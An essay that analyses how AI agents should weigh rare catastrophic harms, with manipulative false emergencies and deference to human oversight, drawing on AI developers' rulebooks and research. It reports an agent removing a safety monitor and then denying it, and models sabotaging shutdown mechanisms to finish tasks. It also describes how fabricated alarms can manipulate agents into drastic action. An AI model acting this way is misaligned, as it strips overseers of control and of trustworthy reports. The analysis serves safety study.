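Askell and colleagues criticise refusing a reasonable request because of "possible but highly unlikely harms", but they also say that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use its help to hurt others. The right response depends on how severe the harm would be, as well as how likely it is. If one user in a million would use an answer to kill 10,000 people, each answer causes a hundredth of a death on average, and few answers are useful enough to justify that. It would be absurd to refuse the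 other 999,999 users if the worst that one user would do is annoy a neighbour.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review of the changes by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), says that the model should warn people who are making a mistake but not substitute its own judgment for theirs. The model should also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and report any disagreement with a decision.

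An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), instructed models not to let a moral argument in a message change how they interpret higher-ranking rules. If two of the highest-ranking rules conflicted, the model was to default to inaction. Mowshowitz found that the new version ranks authorities in fundamentally the same way.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on whether a model should care about the state of the world. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. A model without that goal has less reason to respond to an argument that humanity needs saving. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* reports that many acquaintances prefer OpenAI's approach because they fear that an AI with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it must subvert human control "for the greater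 good". The commenter's first thought was that both companies' models will probably have long-term goals, and that OpenAI's will get them from their instructions.

These documents don't guarantee how a model behaves, and both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules. Constantin (2026) mentions in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

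### Most convincing emergencies are probably false

A person might encounter one convincing argument for drastic action in a lifetime, but a popular AI will encounter many. Some come from safety testers checking how it responds, and others from people who are mistaken or want to manipulate it. The AI can also produce one by accident in its own reasoning.

Suppose an AI has a billion conversations a day. One in 10 billion contains a real emergency in which it ought to do something drastic without permission, and one in a million contains a false emergency that looks just as convincing. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published counts. The AI would meet a real emergency about every ten days and a false one 1,000 times a day. If it acted on all of them, it would take drastic action wrongly about 10,000 times for each time it was right.

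To reach even odds that an emergency is real, the AI would need evidence 10,000 times as likely to appear in a real emergency as in a false one. Ordinary evidence can be that strong. But testers and manipulators supply whatever they expect the AI to find convincing, so a more persuasive message isn't necessarily better evidence, even if it persuades the AI to do something extreme.

### Why unlikely harms still matter in a billion conversations

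These odds are a reason not to take drastic action on the strength of an argument. They aren't a reason to ignore unlikely harms in general. If each of a billion conversations has a one-in-10-million chance of causing some harm, and the AI ignores the chance every time because it is so small, the harm happens about

10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100

times. This is the chemical-plant problem again, with one decision-maker in place of a thousand plants. A limit of one in a million per conversation would allow up to 1,000 harms a day. To keep the expected number to one a year, the limit would have to be about one in 365 billion, and no model can judge a single conversation that finely.

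The developer therefore has to apply the limit to the whole policy, meaning everything the AI will do in response to a given kind of request. Askell and colleagues take a similar approach when they advise Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. They note that this also helps when somebody splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

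Long tasks need the same treatment. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 0.1% chance of serious harm, the chance of harm during the task is nearly 5%. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes giving the agent one budget of extreme risk for the whole task, so that a risky step leaves less for later ones. The method uses rules and other language models to estimate the risk of each step, and the paper acknowledges that these estimates may be biased. The method can also block some useful work.

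The policy approach also makes it necessary to decide which cases belong together, which is difficult. A question about household chemicals looks harmless when grouped with questions about cleaning, but dangerous when grouped with questions about poison gas. The AI also can't tell much from a single conversation about how many similar ones are taking place. The developer can count them, so it is better placed to set the limit.

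Measuring such rare failures is becoming easier. In 500 ordinary trials, a tester has about a 5% chance of seeing a harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000 trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate a probability that small from 500 samples. The tester alters the model to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the change.

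### Shared mistakes

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If the one-in-10-million failures are independent, the daily total will nearly always be between 70 and 130. At the other extreme, a single flaw might have a one-in-10-million chance of affecting all billion conversations on the same day. The expected number of harms is still 100 a day, but almost every day has none, and one day in 10 million has a billion. Real systems are somewhere in between. Months without harm are much weaker evidence of safety if failures happen together.

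Asking a second copy of the same model doesn't help much, because it tends to make the same errors. Even models from different companies may share errors. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the models' mean estimate of this risk was 10.2%, and that 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among 1,321 AI researchers, and it fell from 5.5 points for the older half of the models to 3.4 for the newer half.

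It would be a mistake to read this agreement as hundreds of separate opinions in favour of 10%. The models learned from much of the same text, and could all have learned the same figure from it. When *n* estimates have errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, the models are equivalent to about two independent ones. Nobody knows the actual correlation, because measuring the errors requires knowing the right answer, but even a modest correlation makes most of the models redundant.

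### Responding to an alarming argument

Imagine an AI agent that helps run a regional electricity grid. A message arrives with convincing evidence that attackers have taken over a laboratory and will release a lethal germ within the hour, killing a million people. Cutting the region's power would stop them, but about 200 people would die in hospitals, in cold homes and on the roads. The agent has four options.

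| Response | Cost | Reversible? | If the argument is wrong | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | None at first | Only until the release | No harm | Every copy would also ignore a real attack |
| Investigate | Minutes of delay | Yes | The agent wastes some effort | The sender may have planted more evidence, and time may run out |
| Tell the operators | Their attention | Mostly | They deal with a false alarm | After enough false alarms, they may stop listening |
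| Cut the power | About 200 deaths | No | 200 people die for nothing | Anyone who can fake the evidence controls the grid |

If the message has a one-in-10,000 chance of being true, ignoring it would lead to 100 expected deaths and cutting the power would lead to 200. Telling the operators would lead to only ten, if they would stop nine out of ten real attacks and recognise false alarms. Investigating first makes the warning more useful, because a five-minute check that rules out 99% of false alarms and no real ones would raise the chance that a remaining alarm is real to about one in 100.

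Telling people about possible catastrophes is practical even across all copies of an AI. If the copies sent a thousand reports a day and each took half an hour to review, about 60 people could handle them. Those people would also see patterns that no single copy can, such as the same message about a laboratory appearing in 300 conversations. For less extreme cases, Askell and colleagues already tell Claude to refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business that deployed it.

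A serious weakness of this calculation, though, is that the sender can make drastic action look like the best choice by changing one word, just as the mugger does by raising his offer. If the message says "a billion" instead of "a million" and the chance stays at one in 10,000, telling the operators leads to 10,000 expected deaths, because they would fail to stop one real attack in ten. Cutting the power still leads to only 200.

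The people who want the power to be cut also choose how many deaths to claim, which gives the sceptic discussed earlier the reason they needed to trust an argument less as its stakes grow. If the agent obeys larger claims, these people will make larger claims, and false alarms about a billion deaths will become more common while real threats of that size will not. Telling the operators becomes the better choice again once the chance that the message is true falls below one in 500,000. The chance may well be that low, since real threats to a billion people are extremely rare, but nobody has measured it.

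If an AI has a firm rule against acting alone, it doesn't have to estimate this probability, and the rule removes the reason to inflate the estimate. Askell and colleagues mostly prefer judgment to rules, but they favor rules where errors would be severe or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

### Responding to a reassuring argument

Now an engineer asks the same agent to disconnect a nuclear plant's backup power for maintenance. According to a report, the chance of an accident is one in a billion, and an accident would kill 100,000 people. Suppose that, as with the machine described at the start, allowing for a possible flaw in the report raises the risk to about one in a million, or 0.1 expected deaths each time. If copies of the agent do this 1,000 times a year based on similar reports, they cause about 100 expected deaths a year.

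| Response | Cost | Reversible? | If the argument is wrong | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | None at first | Not after an accident | Up to 100,000 people die | The same flaw may affect every plant |
| Investigate | Some delay | Yes | The agent may find the flaw | It may rely on the same documents and repeat the mistake |
| Ask someone independent | A longer delay | Yes | They may find the flaw | People often approve requests out of habit |
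| Refuse | The plant goes without maintenance | Usually | The refusal prevents an accident | Neglected equipment is dangerous too |

Maintenance can usually wait a day, so it is worth having someone independent check the report. The report's author is a poor choice, as is anyone whose bonus depends on finishing the work. Refusing outright would make sense only if nobody could check the report and the maintenance prevented few accidents. An agent that refused whenever it couldn't rule out a disaster would never do anything, as the pencil example shows.

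Even when an AI is almost sure it is being tested, the small chance that its actions are real can matter. If it is 99.9% sure, and the act would kill 1,000 people in the real world, going ahead would cause one expected death. The thought that nothing it does is real may still be the most tempting reassurance for an AI, because developers constantly test models in invented situations and the suspicion will often be right. The new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that this mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action might be real too. The rule also makes tests more informative, because testers learn very little from a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test.

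Doubt raises the agent's estimate of the risk at the nuclear plant and lowers its estimate of the threat from the laboratory. In both cases it is a reason to leave things as they are until somebody has checked. Defaulting to inaction works well when waiting keeps the options open, but badly when the agent is already in the middle of a task. If an AI is controlling an aircraft or a patient's medication, stopping may be the drastic choice, so its developers need to decide beforehand what the safe fallback is.

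### When the people in charge are wrong

Telling people is useful only if they respond sensibly. They might be asleep, too slow, or on the attackers' side. Experts can also be wrong, as those in charge of Castle Bravo were about the bomb's yield. In a real emergency, an AI that waits for permission may fail to prevent a disaster it could have stopped.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse when an AI that wants what a person wants should let that person decide. They prove that the AI will always accept supervision from a fully rational person. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the AI will accept supervision only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what the person wants.

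A small example shows why uncertainty matters. An action is worth 10 if the AI has understood the situation and −1,000 if it hasn't, and the AI sees a 1% chance that it hasn't. Acting alone is worth

(0.99 × 10) − (0.01 × 1,000) = −0.1

Deferring to a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time is worth 7.9, because that person usually permits the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. But if the AI is certain it has understood, acting alone is worth 10 and deferring only 9. Acting alone becomes the better choice when the chance of misunderstanding falls below about one in 900.

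An alarming argument can therefore undermine an AI's deference to the people in charge, both by making the AI more certain that drastic action is right and by making those people seem too confused to be worth asking. Careful human arguments are wrong often enough that an AI would rarely be justified in putting its chance of misunderstanding below one in 900 because of a single argument, particularly one that somebody else supplied.

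Benavoli and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard that gives shutdown instructions absolute priority over the AI's other tasks. No amount of value elsewhere could then outweigh such an instruction, so a mugger would gain nothing by raising the stakes. But absolute priority can also produce fanaticism. Almost any action has some tiny chance of interfering with a future shutdown, and an AI that gave absolute weight to that chance would do nothing except try to reduce it. The priority therefore has to cover only actual disobedience, not every remote possibility of it.

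Current systems may not follow even the simpler rule. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and others in which several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even though there was no emergency. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions.

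An AI can defer to human oversight and still refuse tasks. Askell and colleagues want Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines a task, and say that accepting oversight is not blind obedience. An AI can refuse to release the germ itself, and say why, without seizing control of the grid to stop somebody else from releasing it. But when refusing and warning are both useless, a firm rule against acting alone would result in deaths.

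People can reduce that drawback by authorising some emergency actions in advance. The shutdown software at Sizewell B acts without human approval, but engineers chose its single action beforehand, and it responds to plant instruments, whose readings are harder to fake than messages. The grid's owners could similarly let the agent disconnect one laboratory for ten minutes if two separate alarms go off. This would be less useful against an attack nobody had foreseen, but a forged message could then do no worse than cut power to one building.
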